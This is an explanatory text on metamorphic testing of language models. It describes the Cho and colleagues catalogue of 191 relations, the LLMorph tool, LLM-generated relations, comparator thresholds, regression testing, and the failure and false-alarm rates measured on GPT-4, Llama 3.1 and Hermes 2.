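Before 2018, testers could look up relations in METWIKI, an online repository that Xie, Li and colleagues introduced in 2016. Its relations came from a general survey of metamorphic testing and included none for language. Cho and colleagues report that they could no longer reach the site.

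They built their own catalogue from published papers, in five steps:

1. They searched Google Scholar, which covers preprints as well as journals and conferences, for papers dated from 1 January 1998 to 30 June 2024. A paper had to contain "metamorphic test", "metamorphic testing" or "metamorphic relation", along with "LLM", "language model", "NLP" (short for natural language processing) or the full phrase. This produced 1,024 papers.
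2. They kept the papers that used metamorphic testing on a natural-language system and stated their relations explicitly. They rejected papers in languages other than English and papers that tested only for fairness or bias.
3. They looked for relevant papers they had missed by following references backward and forward from the ones they had kept, a method known as *snowballing*. They ended up with 44 papers.
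4. Cho, the first author, read all 44, rewrote every relation in a common notation and added a short description.
5. All three authors went through the list together. They discussed each relation, removed duplicates and reread papers where necessary until they agreed.

The result was 191 relations for 24 tasks. They also put the list online as *MT4NLP*.

A catalogue made this way records relations that someone has already used, so each comes with at least one worked application. Most have also been through some form of peer review, since only four of the 44 papers were preprints with no journal or conference version. But the search terms favour papers that use the word "metamorphic". Many researchers alter inputs in the same ways but call their work a study of robustness or consistency, and their papers could be included only if they were found through the references. Because one person did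 the first reading, there is no independent list for checking how many relations were missed at that stage.

METAL is one of the 44 papers. Twelve of its thirteen functions became MR-1 to MR-12. The thirteenth, which states the user's demographic group, was outside the scope of the search because it tests fairness. METAL therefore contributed 12 relations by this method of counting, although it has 273 by the other.

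### What the number 191 counts

Cho and colleagues kept relations that differ only in detail. At least nine of the 191 replace words with synonyms and require an equivalent output:

| Relation | What the tester replaces | Task |
|---|---|---|
| MR-8 | Any words | Several |
| MR-17 | Nouns | Several |
| MR-18 | Verbs | Several |
| MR-72 | Words in the premise | Inference |
| MR-73 | Words in the hypothesis | Inference |
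| MR-123 | Any words | Question answering |
| MR-134 | Adjectives | Question answering |
| MR-148 | Nouns | Sentiment analysis |
| MR-181 | Verbs | Translation |

Their reason for separating these is sound, since a system may handle new nouns but not new verbs. But the same reason would justify many more relations than the catalogue contains. Sentiment analysis has a nouns-only version but no verbs-only one, presumably because nobody had published one. MR-8 and MR-123 are also hard to tell apart. MR-8's listed tasks include question answering, so going by the short descriptions, the catalogue lists the same relation twice for the same task.

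The catalogue also separates relations by the part of the input that changes. For chatbots that play a character, MR-41 swaps letters in the character's description, MR-42 swaps them in the user's message, and MR-43 does both. When Cho and colleagues ran 36 of the relations, they also distinguished the parts of an input but counted all the versions as one relation.

Another way to count is by task. The catalogue gives a number of relations for each of the 24 tasks, and these add up to 254. The total is higher than 191 because the first 20 relations belong to several tasks each and account for 83 of the 254 entries. The other 171 relations have one entry each. Here is how the total would change under different rules:

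| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Combine the nine synonym relations into one | 183 |
| Count as Cho and colleagues do | 191 |
| Count each relation once for every task | 254 |
| Count each relation once for every task and for each of METAL's four ways of making a change | 1,016 |

The number of tasks depends on similar choices. Question answering appears as four tasks: with a passage, without one, with yes-or-no answers and with multiple-choice options. Dialogue and plagiarism detection each appear as two. Counting each of these three as a single task would give 19 tasks instead of 24.

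Even the relations in a single paper can be counted in several ways. *Evaluation of Chinese Natural Language Processing System Based on Metamorphic Testing* has three general patterns, seven relations that follow them, and a concrete version of each relation for each task, so someone adding it to a catalogue could reasonably count three, seven or a larger number.

For these reasons, the number of relations for a task is a poor measure of how much researchers have studied it. Sentiment analysis, for example, has more relations than translation, but they come from four papers, while those for translation come from 14. Four tasks, including plagiarism detection without a query and deciding which words refer to the same person or thing, have one relation each. One thorough paper could move any of these tasks near the top of the list.

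The number of papers listed for each task is also a minimum, because when several papers used the same relation for the same task, Cho and colleagues cited only the most recent. Four of the 44 papers extend earlier ones by the same researchers, and the catalogue credits the shared relations to the later paper.

### Asking a language model for relations

Both of these methods need experts in the field, and reading 44 papers closely takes a long time. A language model can propose relations in seconds, but Cho and colleagues note that the recent studies of this idea concern ordinary software, such as tax preparation programs, rather than language systems.

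Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, had GPT-4 propose five relations for the parking function of a self-driving car. In an earlier study, they had given GPT-3.5 the same prompts. The same experts marked both sets from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, and these are the averages:

| Criterion | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.2 | 3.4 |
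| Applicability to many inputs | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Novelty | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Clarity | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Relevance to safety | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ease of computation | 5.0 | 5.0 |

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in clarity. GPT-3.5 tended to restate what the parking system should do instead of relating one test to another, while GPT-4 specified a source input and both halves of the relation. Correctness differed by only 0.2, which, with five relations from each model, amounts to one mark on one relation.

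An average mark also doesn't show how many proposals were wrong. One of GPT-4's relations changes the size of the vehicle and requires that it still park successfully. The experts gave this 4 out of 5 for correctness, but a system would be right to refuse to park a van in a space for a small car. A tester can also check the requirement that the vehicle park safely on a single run, without a second input, like the rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1.

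The experts gave GPT-4's proposals low marks for novelty, finding that most resembled relations already in the literature. GPT-4 may have reproduced these from its training text, so its success with a well-studied system is weak evidence that it could find relations for a new one. Zhang and colleagues had also found in their earlier study that GPT-3.5 did better when asked for a few relations than for many, which is a drawback for building a long catalogue.

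They then had GPT-4 propose relations for nine more systems, some of which included machine learning, and concluded that it could produce good ones for a wide range of software. For this evaluation they dropped the criterion of relevance to safety, which means little for many programs, and added one for completeness, which requires a proposal to include a source input, an input relation and an output relation. Human experts and a customised version of GPT scored the proposals. The human scores are better evidence, since two GPT models may miss the same errors.

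### Starting from a system's requirements

A model that has never seen a program can only guess at its properties. Shin, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, therefore give ChatGPT a document describing what the software should do. When they asked for relations in a single request, they got nothing meaningful, so they divided the task into four steps:

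1. Explain that the aim is to derive metamorphic relations from a technical document.
2. Supply the document.
3. Ask for the sentences about the system's inputs and outputs that an engineer might use.
4. Ask the model to rewrite those sentences as relations.

In their example, the requirements for an online shop include letting customers narrow a search by criteria such as price and brand. The resulting relation is that adding a filter should reduce the number of results or make them match the filter more closely.

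This is a sensible starting point, but it is too vague to be a good test. If every result already satisfies the filter, a correct shop returns the same list, which is neither shorter nor a closer match. A stricter version would require every filtered result to appear in the original list. With S(q) for the full set of results for a search q, and S(q, c) for the results after adding a filter c, that is

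$$S(q, c) \subseteq S(q)$$

This allows the list to stay the same and also catches a shop that returns fewer results but includes some that were not there before.

Shin and colleagues applied the method to 83 pages of documents about four Siemens applications, used for designing ships, wind turbines and aircraft propulsion and for studying noise from moving air. They then asked Siemens practitioners whether each relation was easy to understand, relevant and helpful for writing tests. The responses were encouraging, but Shin and colleagues concluded that the relations needed to be more specific to the software under test.

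The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. An online shop has a document describing what a filter does, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the requirements for a chatbot may be no more precise than "helpful" or "harmless". A team that uses a language model for one narrow job, such as sorting complaints, could write more exact requirements and derive relations from them.

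### A survey that classifies papers

The survey that Zheng and colleagues published in May 2026 covers 93 studies, more than twice as many as the catalogue, but it does not list relations. It sorts the studies into two groups and counts a study in both if it fits both. Studies in the first group use metamorphic testing to examine language models and the systems built on them, and the survey divides them by purpose and by application, such as dialogue or retrieval-augmented generation. Studies in the second group use language models to carry out metamorphic testing, and the survey divides them by which part of the testing the model does. For example, *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines the discovery of relations, while other studies have models write the code for changing inputs or run whole cycles of testing.

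Counting papers avoids having to decide whether two synonym relations are the same, but it doesn't measure how many relations a tester can choose from. A paper with 20 relations counts the same as a paper with one, and a study in the second group may propose none for language.

The survey also includes studies up to 2026 and finds especially rapid growth after 2024, whereas the search for the catalogue stopped in mid-2024. The survey covers studies of fairness, which the catalogue excludes. Someone who wants a relation to run on a classifier will find it faster in the catalogue, but the survey is the better place to start for tests of agents or retrieval-augmented generation.

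## How a relation becomes a running test

A metamorphic relation in a catalogue is a description that still has to be implemented. *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, the online version of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni's list, gives each relation as one phrase about the inputs and another about the outputs. For MR-51, these are "Paraphrase text" and "Equivalence". To run it, a tester first has to decide how to generate the paraphrases and how similar two answers must be to count as equivalent.

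LLMorph, the open-source tool that Cho and colleagues wrote for their experiments, puts such decisions into code for 36 of the 191 relations.

### The parts of LLMorph

The user supplies four things:

- a language model to test, which LLMorph reaches through OpenAI's programming interface unless the user edits the code to use another service or a model on their own computer
- a file of source inputs, without labels
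- one or more tasks, each with its task prompt (LLMorph comes with question answering, inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction)
- the relations to test

In code, a relation consists of an input transformation, a comparator and sometimes *validity checks*, which are conditions the inputs and outputs must meet for the relation to apply. LLMorph runs a test for each combination of source input, task and relation.

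The test in which GPT-4o changed its answer from "unknown" to "cirque" looks like this in simplified code:

```
question  = "What geological features formed by glaciers?"
passage   = "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque."

source    = (passage, question)
follow_up = add_random_spaces(source)

answer_1  = ask(GPT-4o, QA_prompt, source)       # "unknown"
answer_2  = ask(GPT-4o, QA_prompt, follow_up)    # "cirque"

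if not same_meaning(answer_1, answer_2):
    report violation
```

The task prompt has one slot for the passage and one for the question. It also includes an instruction to answer in a short sentence, or with "unknown" if there is no answer. Short answers help the comparator because they contain less irrelevant wording.

LLMorph writes every test group to a result file, with these fields:

| Field | Content in this test |
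|---|---|
| `source_input` | The original passage and question |
| `source_output` | "unknown" |
| `followup_inputs` | The text with added spaces |
| `followup_outputs` | "cirque" |
| `relation` | Whether the outputs satisfied the output relation (here they did not) |
| `verification_failure` | The result of any validity checks |

A user can start a small LLMorph run from the command line by naming the model, the task, the relation, the input file and a folder for the results. For a larger run, a configuration file can list several models and a set of relations for each task. The file also sets how often LLMorph saves its progress and which model carries out the transformations.

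The task prompts are in separate text files, so a team can add its own task without programming. To add a relation, the team writes one Python function for the transformation and another for the comparator, then adds the relation to a list. If a language model will do either job, the team writes a prompt instead of that function.

### Which 36 relations

Cho and colleagues chose the 36 relations from the catalogue on practical grounds, not at random. They looked for relations that researchers commonly use across tasks, relations published for one task that seemed to suit others, and some that apply to only one task. They also favoured easy-to-understand relations, to reduce the risk of implementing one wrongly.

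Another criterion was inclusion in METAL, the source of MR-1 to MR-12, but the results cover only MR-1 to MR-10. MR-11 and MR-12, which remove and replace sentences, are missing, probably because the catalogue lists them only for summarisation and information retrieval, tasks LLMorph doesn't include.

### Plain functions and prompted models

Cho and colleagues list 15 relations that they implemented with ordinary functions. Most of these change characters, add text or reorder sentences. To simulate keyboard mistakes (MR-126), LLMorph uses NLPAug, an open-source library for altering text. To add an irrelevant sentence at the end (MR-84), it joins two pieces of text. Such functions need very little computation, and a tester can read the code to see what they do. However, the list also includes back-translation (MR-120), which requires calling a translation system.

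Rules are much harder to write for paraphrase, negation and changes between active and passive voice. A program that makes sentences passive has to find the object, move it and change the verb, and it must leave "Anna has two sisters" alone because that sentence has no natural passive. For complex changes, Cho and colleagues prompt a language model, Hermes 2. Their prompt for MR-51 is:

> Paraphrase the following text: "{TEXT}" Only output the changed text, nothing else.

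LLMorph replaces {TEXT} with the source text. The second sentence of the prompt matters because any other text the model wrote, such as "Here is a paraphrase:", would become part of the follow-up input.

The transformation prompts are *few-shot*, meaning they include a few worked examples. Cho and colleagues used the same general examples for every task so they could compare a relation's results across tasks. The task prompts are *zero-shot*, with no examples, because examples might have favoured some answers over others.

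A prompted model usually writes grammatical sentences, whereas the output of a word-replacement program often needs a grammar check. But the model may change the meaning or return the text unchanged. Cho and colleagues did not formally measure how often Hermes 2 did either, though their preliminary test results seemed reasonable. They thought GPT-4 might do better, but OpenAI's request limits would have slowed them down.

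MR-150, which replaces full stops with exclamation marks, is outside the list of 15 but needs only one line of code, not a language model. Either the list is incomplete or the implementation of MR-150 used a language model unnecessarily.

A language model can also write the transformation function instead of altering each text itself. Zheng and colleagues describe MR-Adopt, a tool for ordinary Java software. Developers often write a test with two related inputs, such as a date and the following day, but no code that turns the first into the second. MR-Adopt gives the pair to a language model, which infers the rule and writes a function that works on other dates. It recovered a working transformation for over 72% of such incomplete relations in open-source projects. This suits exact rules such as adding a day, and the tester can inspect the function before using it. It would not help much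 with paraphrase, for which nobody can write a good short function.

### Three tests from one relation

In an inference task, LLMorph can paraphrase the premise, the hypothesis or both, which gives three follow-up inputs from one source input and one relation. If the answer changes only when the hypothesis is paraphrased, the tester knows to look for the cause there. LLMorph can treat a question and its passage the same way.

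The published counts show this. Relations that Cho and colleagues ran only on inference or only on sentiment analysis have 3,013 test groups across the three models, and those they ran only on relation extraction have 2,165. MR-5, add spaces, has 23,256, which is exactly what three versions each for question answering and inference would give:

$$3 \times 3{,}013 + 3 \times 3{,}013 + 3{,}013 + 2{,}165 = 23{,}256$$

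Question answering and inference therefore supply more than three-quarters of the groups for MR-5, and its overall failure rate mostly reflects those two tasks.

Some combinations do not make sense. The count for MR-84 fits four versions across question answering and inference rather than six. Cho and colleagues may have left out the versions that add a sentence to the hypothesis, because the added sentence can change the correct label.

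### Comparing the outputs

The comparator depends on the form of the output. The examples in this table are invented:

| Output | Comparator | Counts as the same | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a few labels | Exact match | "neutral" and "neutral" | "neutral" and "entailment" |
| Several items | Set comparison | "Curie, Warsaw" and "Warsaw, Curie" | "Curie, Warsaw" and "Curie" |
| A number | Difference of up to 0.1 | 0.70 and 0.78 | 0.70 and 0.85 |
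| Free text | Similarity of meaning | "Paris" and "It is Paris" | "Paris" and "unknown" |

The numerical rule is stricter than CheckList's, because a large change in the sentiment score is a violation even if the label stays the same.

For free text, LLMorph uses a small model called paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 to turn each answer into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. If the lists had only two numbers each, (1, 0) and (3, 4) would have a similarity of

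$$\frac{1 \times 3 + 0 \times 4}{1 \times 5} = 0.6$$

where 1 and 5 are the lengths of the two lists drawn as arrows.

Terragni points out that this score effectively becomes part of the test oracle, so a wrong score produces a wrong verdict. The score may be too low for "Unknown" and "The passage does not give a date", which mean the same in context. It may well be too high for "The museum opened in 1987" and "The museum opened in 1992", which are different answers but share most of their wording.

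### Scores between 0.4 and 0.8

LLMorph's default similarity thresholds are 0.8 for "equivalent" and 0.4 for "different". To choose them, Cho and colleagues first applied a single threshold of 0.6, inspired by METAL, to pairs of outputs from preliminary tests. They then inspected the results by hand and picked the thresholds that kept 75% of the true positives, the alarms that pointed to real faults.

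They write that two texts count as equivalent if their similarity is above a threshold, but they do not spell out what happens to scores between the two. The numbers allow two rules:

- Under a *strict* rule, an equivalence relation requires a similarity of at least 0.8, and a difference relation requires at most 0.4.
- Under a *lenient* rule, an equivalence relation fails only if the similarity is below 0.4, and a difference relation fails only if it is above 0.8.

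Suppose a model answers "Paris" to the source input and "The capital is Paris, which lies on the Seine" to the follow-up, and the similarity is 0.65. (The figure is invented.)

| What the relation requires | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | Violation | Pass |
| A different answer | Violation | Pass |

The strict rule is the plainest reading of "equivalent (0.8 by default)". But it would count these two answers as neither the same nor different, so they would fail whatever the relation required.

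The lenient rule better fits the account of the tuning, in which Cho and colleagues chose separate thresholds to reduce false alarms. The strict rule raises more alarms than the single threshold of 0.6 and would keep every true positive, while the lenient rule raises fewer alarms and could lose a quarter of the true positives. This is not conclusive, because Cho and colleagues may have calculated the 75% from all the real faults in the sample, not only those that 0.6 had caught. Anyone who reuses the two thresholds should check the code to see which rule applies.

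A tester could also give scores in the middle a separate verdict. Zheng and colleagues describe AgentAssay, a framework for testing AI agents whose verdicts are pass, fail and inconclusive. It includes "inconclusive" because agents behave differently from run to run, but that verdict would also suit an uncertain comparator. A person, or a slower and more accurate comparator, could then examine only the inconclusive pairs.

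### Validity checks and the negated hypothesis

A negated hypothesis shows why some relations need conditions. MR-76 requires the opposite label after the negation, but "neutral" has no opposite. LLMorph does not include MR-76, but a tester could write it in the same form, with an invented answer from the model:

```
premise    = "The man is playing the flute"
hypothesis = "The man is making music"

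negated    = ask(transformer, negation_prompt, hypothesis)
             # "The man is not making music"
if negated == hypothesis:
    discard                  # the transformer changed nothing

answer_1   = ask(model, NLI_prompt, premise, hypothesis)   # "entailment"
if answer_1 == "neutral":
    discard                  # no opposite label exists

answer_2   = ask(model, NLI_prompt, premise, negated)      # "neutral"

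if answer_2 != opposite(answer_1):
    report violation
```

The model should have answered "contradiction", so the test reports a violation. For a hypothesis whose correct first answer was "neutral", the second check would have discarded the test group instead of reporting a false alarm.

The test can still produce errors despite these checks. The checks would accept the transformer output "The man is not dancing", which differs from the hypothesis but does not negate it. If the model wrongly answers "neutral" to the source input, the second check discards a test group that contains a real error.

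Cho and colleagues added separate validity checks to make implementation easier, though they acknowledge that metamorphic relations do not usually have them. Under the traditional definition, the "if" part of a relation concerns only the inputs, but the check for "neutral" depends on an output. The tester could keep to that definition by moving the condition to the "then" part: if the first answer is "entailment", the second must be "contradiction", and vice versa. The same test groups would then cause violations, but the failure rate would change. For example, if 400 of 1,000 source answers are "neutral" and 90 of the other 600 groups are violations, the failure rate is 9% when the 400 groups count as passes and 15% when the tester discards them.

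### One model in two roles

By default, LLMorph uses the model under test to write the follow-up inputs, so the user needs access to only one model. But a model may handle its own wording more easily than wording from another source, and if it misinterprets a word when paraphrasing, it may repeat the error when answering. METAL's results for PaLM and Llama 2 are consistent with this concern.

Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, one of the three models they tested, to alter the texts for all three, so each model received the same follow-up inputs. They recognise that this may have biased Hermes 2's results and suggest using a separate model for the transformations. Any advantage Hermes 2 gained did not stop it from having the highest failure rate of the three.

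### Fixed or random answers

A model's answers can vary even when the temperature is set to 0. The model may choose at random between words with equal scores, and Zheng and colleagues add that differences in hardware and software can change an answer. If the finished product uses a higher temperature, a test at 0 also misses some of the behaviour users will see.

The alternative is to repeat the test. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed test groups nine more times, with the same follow-up inputs. Of these groups, 62% failed at least six of the ten runs, including the original, and 28% failed all ten. Repeating only the failures takes far fewer runs than repeating everything, and it separates persistent faults from occasional ones. But it cannot find faults in groups that happened to pass the first time.

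Random choices also affect the transformations. Hermes 2 offered no way to fix its random seed, the starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, so the same source text could produce a different paraphrase in another run. Cho and colleagues thought this mattered little when averaged over many inputs, and they saw no large differences in their preliminary runs. It matters more to a developer who wants to reproduce a particular violation, which is a good reason to store every follow-up input.

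### The number of calls

Cho and colleagues report that each source input takes two or three calls to a language model, and that the speed of testing depends mostly on these calls. The cirque test needs two calls, one for each answer, while the negation test needs a third to write the negated hypothesis.

A tester can make fewer model calls by reusing source answers. With 1,000 source inputs and ten function-based relations, running every test from scratch takes 20,000 calls. Storing and reusing the 1,000 source answers reduces this to 11,000, but one unlucky source answer can then cause violations of all ten relations, which would look like ten faults.

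### A language model as judge

LLMorph can also use a prompted language model as the comparator. This *judge* could take the question and both answers as input, whereas an embedding of the answer alone contains no information about the question. The judge should therefore treat "unknown" and "The passage does not give a date" as equivalent, and it could also distinguish 1987 from 1992.

An LLM judge adds a model call to each comparison, may give different verdicts on different runs, and can make mistakes that are hard to predict. It may also share the blind spots of the model under test, especially if they are the same model. Embedding similarity at least gives the same pair the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

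Zheng and colleagues describe Meta-Fair, a set of tools for finding social bias that uses language models to judge whether answers are inconsistent. Mortar, a framework for testing conversations, uses no such judge and presents this as an advantage, on the grounds that these judges are biased. One-word labels can be compared without a judge or embeddings, so the easiest improvement may be to redesign the task to make the model choose from a list.

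### METAL and MTF

METAL uses zero-shot prompts to alter texts with a language model. Cho and colleagues present their few-shot prompts as an improvement, but they did not run the same transformation with and without examples, so they haven't shown how much the examples help. They also describe METAL as a simple Jupyter notebook in which users cannot choose the relations to run.

MTF is an open-source framework for testing web services built on language models, such as Mei-chan, a virtual companion users can talk to. Zheng and colleagues explain that it separates generating inputs from running tests. Testers can combine ready-made *input patterns*, such as paraphrases, synonyms and changes of tone, with *output patterns* that compare meanings. Some input patterns work on words in several languages, while others generate paraphrases only in Japanese or suit only one application.

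MTF's developers also tested the patterns themselves and found that the quality of the transformations and comparators varied considerably between languages and in unusual cases. Variation between languages is to be expected. Japanese does not normally put spaces between words, so a function that swaps words must first split the text into words. An embedding model trained mainly on English may also give lower scores to equivalent answers in Japanese, so a threshold of 0.8 in one language may be too high in another.

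Even a small share of bad transformations can cause many false alarms. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 paraphrases, and 5% of them accidentally change the right answer. A perfect model would change its answer on all 50, and each change would count as a violation. If a less capable model does the same and also fails on 76 of the 950 good paraphrases, the test reports 126 violations, about 40% of them false alarms.

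Transformations borrowed from other researchers can have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of tools that look for defects in code. It found that many publicly shared transformations changed what the code did, although they were supposed to preserve it.

### Testing again after a change

A team can reuse its working tests for *regression testing*, which means repeating tests after a change to check whether anything has got worse. Cho and colleagues suggest running LLMorph automatically whenever a team changes a model, its training or its prompts, and raising an alarm if the failure rate increases significantly. The task prompt stays the same within each test group, but the old and new versions of the system can use different prompts.

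The comparison is fairest if both versions receive the same source and follow-up inputs. Suppose a team runs 1,000 test groups on both:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 835 | 45 |
| **Old version fails** | 20 | 100 |

The failure rate has risen from 12.0% to 14.5%. The 935 groups with the same result in both versions tell the team nothing about which is better, so only the other 65 matter. If the change had made no difference, each of these would have been equally likely to go either way. With b for the groups that only the new version fails and c for those that only the old version fails, a standard measure of the imbalance is

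$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{45 - 20}{\sqrt{65}} \approx 3.1$$

An imbalance this large in either direction would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If the team ignored the pairing and compared 12.0% with 14.5% as if from separate sets of inputs, that probability would be about 10%, and the team might dismiss the change as chance.

This calculation assumes that the test groups are independent. Three versions of one paraphrase test are not independent, so a cautious team would count only one result per source input. The team should also check each relation separately, because an improvement on typing errors could hide a new problem with negation.

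A higher failure rate doesn't always mean a worse system, as Zhou and colleagues' results for DeepSeek Reasoner showed. A new prompt could also lower the rate without improving the system, by making the model answer "unknown" to every question. A team can guard against this by keeping a small set of labelled examples and including some relations that require the answer to change.

If the failure rate rises, the team next inspects the new violations. Cho and colleagues suggest sorting them by relation and similarity score, so that people start with the ones most likely to be real faults. The team can then write correct answers for the inputs that caused those violations and use them as ordinary labelled tests, which takes much less work than labelling the whole set.

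Finding the cause of a failure may be harder than in ordinary software, where a failing test can lead a developer to a particular piece of code. Terragni notes that the cause may lie in the model's billions of parameters and in training data the team has never seen. The team may have to work around the fault by improving the prompt, filtering the outputs or adding other safeguards. It can then rerun the same test groups to check whether the workaround helped.

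## What the tests found, and how many alarms were false

Cho and colleagues used LLMorph to run 36 relations on three models: GPT-4, Hermes 2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They drew 1,000 source inputs at random from each of four public datasets. Overall, 18% of the test groups violated the relation being tested.

| Task | Dataset | Average length of input | Test groups | Failure rate |
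|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | SQuAD2 | 137 words | 205,179 | 12% |
| Inference | SNLI | 20 words | 200,987 | 17% |
| Sentiment analysis | SST2 | 19 words | 75,424 | 25% |
| Relation extraction | Re-DocRED | 182 words | 67,958 | 32% |

These add up to 549,548 test groups, although Cho and colleagues give a total of 561,267 in their text. The 99,099 violations are about 18% of either total.

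Individual relations had failure rates from 0% to 80%. The next table shows the rate for each family, weighted by the number of test groups.

| Family | Relations | Failure rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, symbols and capitals | 12 | 17% | 10–23% |
| Synonyms, paraphrase and other changes of wording | 8 | 17% | 10–37% |
| Added or shuffled sentences | 2 | 12% | 11–14% |
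| Negation, antonyms and missing keywords | 3 | 32% | 27–39% |
| Stronger wording | 3 | 16% | 13–21% |
| Joined or chained statements | 4 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Swapping the two sides of a relation | 2 | 43% | 6–80% |
| Same text submitted again (MR-49) | 1 | 10% | – |

The table leaves out MR-57, which Cho and colleagues ran only on relation extraction and which had a rate of 36%.

The 37% in the second row is for MR-137, which replaces a word with another of the same category and requires the output to stay the same. It comes from relation extraction, where "Anna was born in Lyon" still expresses the same relation if Turin replaces Lyon. But Cho and colleagues also ran it on question answering, where that replacement changes the correct answer to "Where was Anna born?", so many of its violations may be correct behaviour.

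In LLMorph's tests, GPT-4 had a failure rate of 14%, Llama 3.1 had 18% and Hermes 2 had 21%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Terragni still relies on these results in his 2026 article. Zhou and colleagues ran logic tests on newer models and found failure rates of 27% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Those tests use different relations and problems, so they do not show whether newer models would do better on LLMorph's tests.

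The three models may also have been trained on the test material, because all four datasets are public. During their inspection, Cho and colleagues noticed that a model sometimes gave suspiciously good answers to badly garbled inputs. If it had memorised the original texts, it could fail more often on a company's private documents.

### How many violations come from repetition alone

MR-49 works as a control because its follow-up input is identical to its source input. A violation can occur only when the model's answer varies between runs, whether the two answers really differ or the comparator fails to match equivalent ones. A relation whose transformation had no effect would therefore fail at roughly the same rate as MR-49, which is 10%.

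Several relations have rates close to this, including MR-102 (capitals in the question) at 10%, MR-155 (change the tense) at 10% and MR-3 (leetspeak) at 11%. These rates may reflect little more than the models' ordinary inconsistency.

The comparison needs an adjustment, because the relations have different mixes of tasks. Question answering and inference supply 54% of the test groups for MR-49 but 78% of those for MR-102, and these two tasks have the lowest failure rates. If every relation had failed at the average rate for each task, the mix for MR-49 would give 20.7% and the mix for MR-102 would give 17.5%. Assuming that repetition varies between tasks in the same proportions, the baseline for MR-102 is

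$$10\% \times \frac{17.5}{20.7} \approx 8.5\%$$

so its 10% is still only slightly higher. A relation with the same mix and a 17% failure rate, such as paraphrase, has about twice the baseline, so perhaps half of its violations would have occurred without any paraphrasing.

If the answer changes when the question stays the same, that is still a fault, but paraphrasing did not cause it. To measure a transformation's effect, a tester should run MR-49 on every task and compare the rates task by task.

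### The same answers checked against labels

The four datasets come with labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer to each source input was right. Every test group then has one of four outcomes:

| Task | Both checks pass | Only the label check fails | Only the relation fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
| Inference | 59% | 23% | 13% | 6% |
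| Sentiment analysis | 59% | 13% | 22% | 5% |
| Relation extraction | 9% | 57% | 4% | 30% |
| **Overall, approximately** | **53%** | **27%** | **11%** | **10%** |

All these figures are shares of test groups, although Cho and colleagues at one point describe the 11% as a share of failures. At least one check failed in about 48% of the groups. Of those groups, 77% failed the label check, 44% failed the relation, and 23% failed only the relation.

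The label check covers only the answer to the source input. If that answer is right but the relation fails, the answer to the follow-up input is most likely wrong, and the label check could not have found that error. Some of these failures are false alarms, though, so the 11% overstates how many extra errors the relations found.

The 27% also overstates the number of separate errors. In the inference task, each model's answer to a source input appears in about 67 test groups, one for every relation and version that uses the input, so a single wrong answer can add as many as 67 groups to the table.

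The figures also show that a single violation is only weak evidence of an error in the source answer. Of the groups whose source answer did not match the label, 27% were violations, compared with 17% of those whose source answer did match. Most groups with an error in the source answer therefore passed.

Relation extraction stands out because the first answer failed to match the label in 87% of the groups. The models were probably wrong less often than that, because Re-DocRED lists several possible relations for an example and Cho and colleagues chose one at random as the label. David Bowie could be both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that gave one answer would fail if the label was the other.

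### Inspecting violations by hand

To find out how many alarms were real, Cho and colleagues picked three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation. They divided these among themselves and reviewed them on a web page that highlighted the differences between the two inputs and between the two outputs. They judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms.

They give the number of inspected cases as 937 in the introduction and 967 in the body of the paper. The 36 relations formed 108 pairs with the four tasks, so inspecting three violations from each pair on each of the three models would make 972 cases. 967 fits this plan if a few combinations had fewer than three violations. Terragni repeats the figure of 937.

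The false alarms had these causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The transformation changed the input too much or too little | "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" |
| The comparator did not recognise two ways of saying that the answer is unknown | "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning |
| The model gave two different but correct relations | "son" and "successor" for Charles I and Charles II |
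| The comparator misjudged some other pair of outputs | – |
| The relation made no sense for the input | One case, from MR-155 (change the tense) |
| Other | The model returned an empty answer |

Bad transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. In question answering, the "unknown" problem caused 31% of the false alarms, and in relation extraction, the problem of several correct answers caused 24%. Inference had no comparator errors, because LLMorph only had to check whether two labels were identical. The share of false alarms was similar for all three models, but in Cho and colleagues' tool paper it ranged from 0% to 70% across relations and tasks.

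Only one person judged each case, so the 62% depends on individual judgement. Some cases must have been difficult, since people might reasonably disagree about whether a misspelling is still readable or whether a paraphrase has shifted the meaning.

Cho and colleagues also collected the false-alarm rates that earlier researchers had reported for language systems:

| Task | Studies | Lowest and highest rate |
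|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0–57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0–38% |
| Finding names in a text | 1 | 2–20% |
| Finding words that refer to the same thing | 1 | 0% |
| Several tasks | 1 | 2–8% |

The LLMorph paper concludes that testing large language models does not produce substantially more false alarms than testing older systems. The translation studies support this, but LLMorph did not test translation. Of the seven studies on other tasks, six had no false-alarm rate above 20%, well below LLMorph's average of 38%.

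That gap may be due to the choice of relations rather than the models. The earlier researchers mostly designed their relations for one task, while Cho and colleagues deliberately tried many relations on tasks they weren't written for. The studies also differ in their standards for a real fault, so the ranges are only a rough guide.

### The relation with an 80% failure rate

MR-142 requires the inverse answer when the tester swaps the pair, and the models violated it in 80% of 2,165 test groups. Cho and colleagues name MR-142, MR-9 (insert a word) and MR-154 (use capitals for emphasis) as relations with many failures and few false alarms, and suggest that developers could run these three first.

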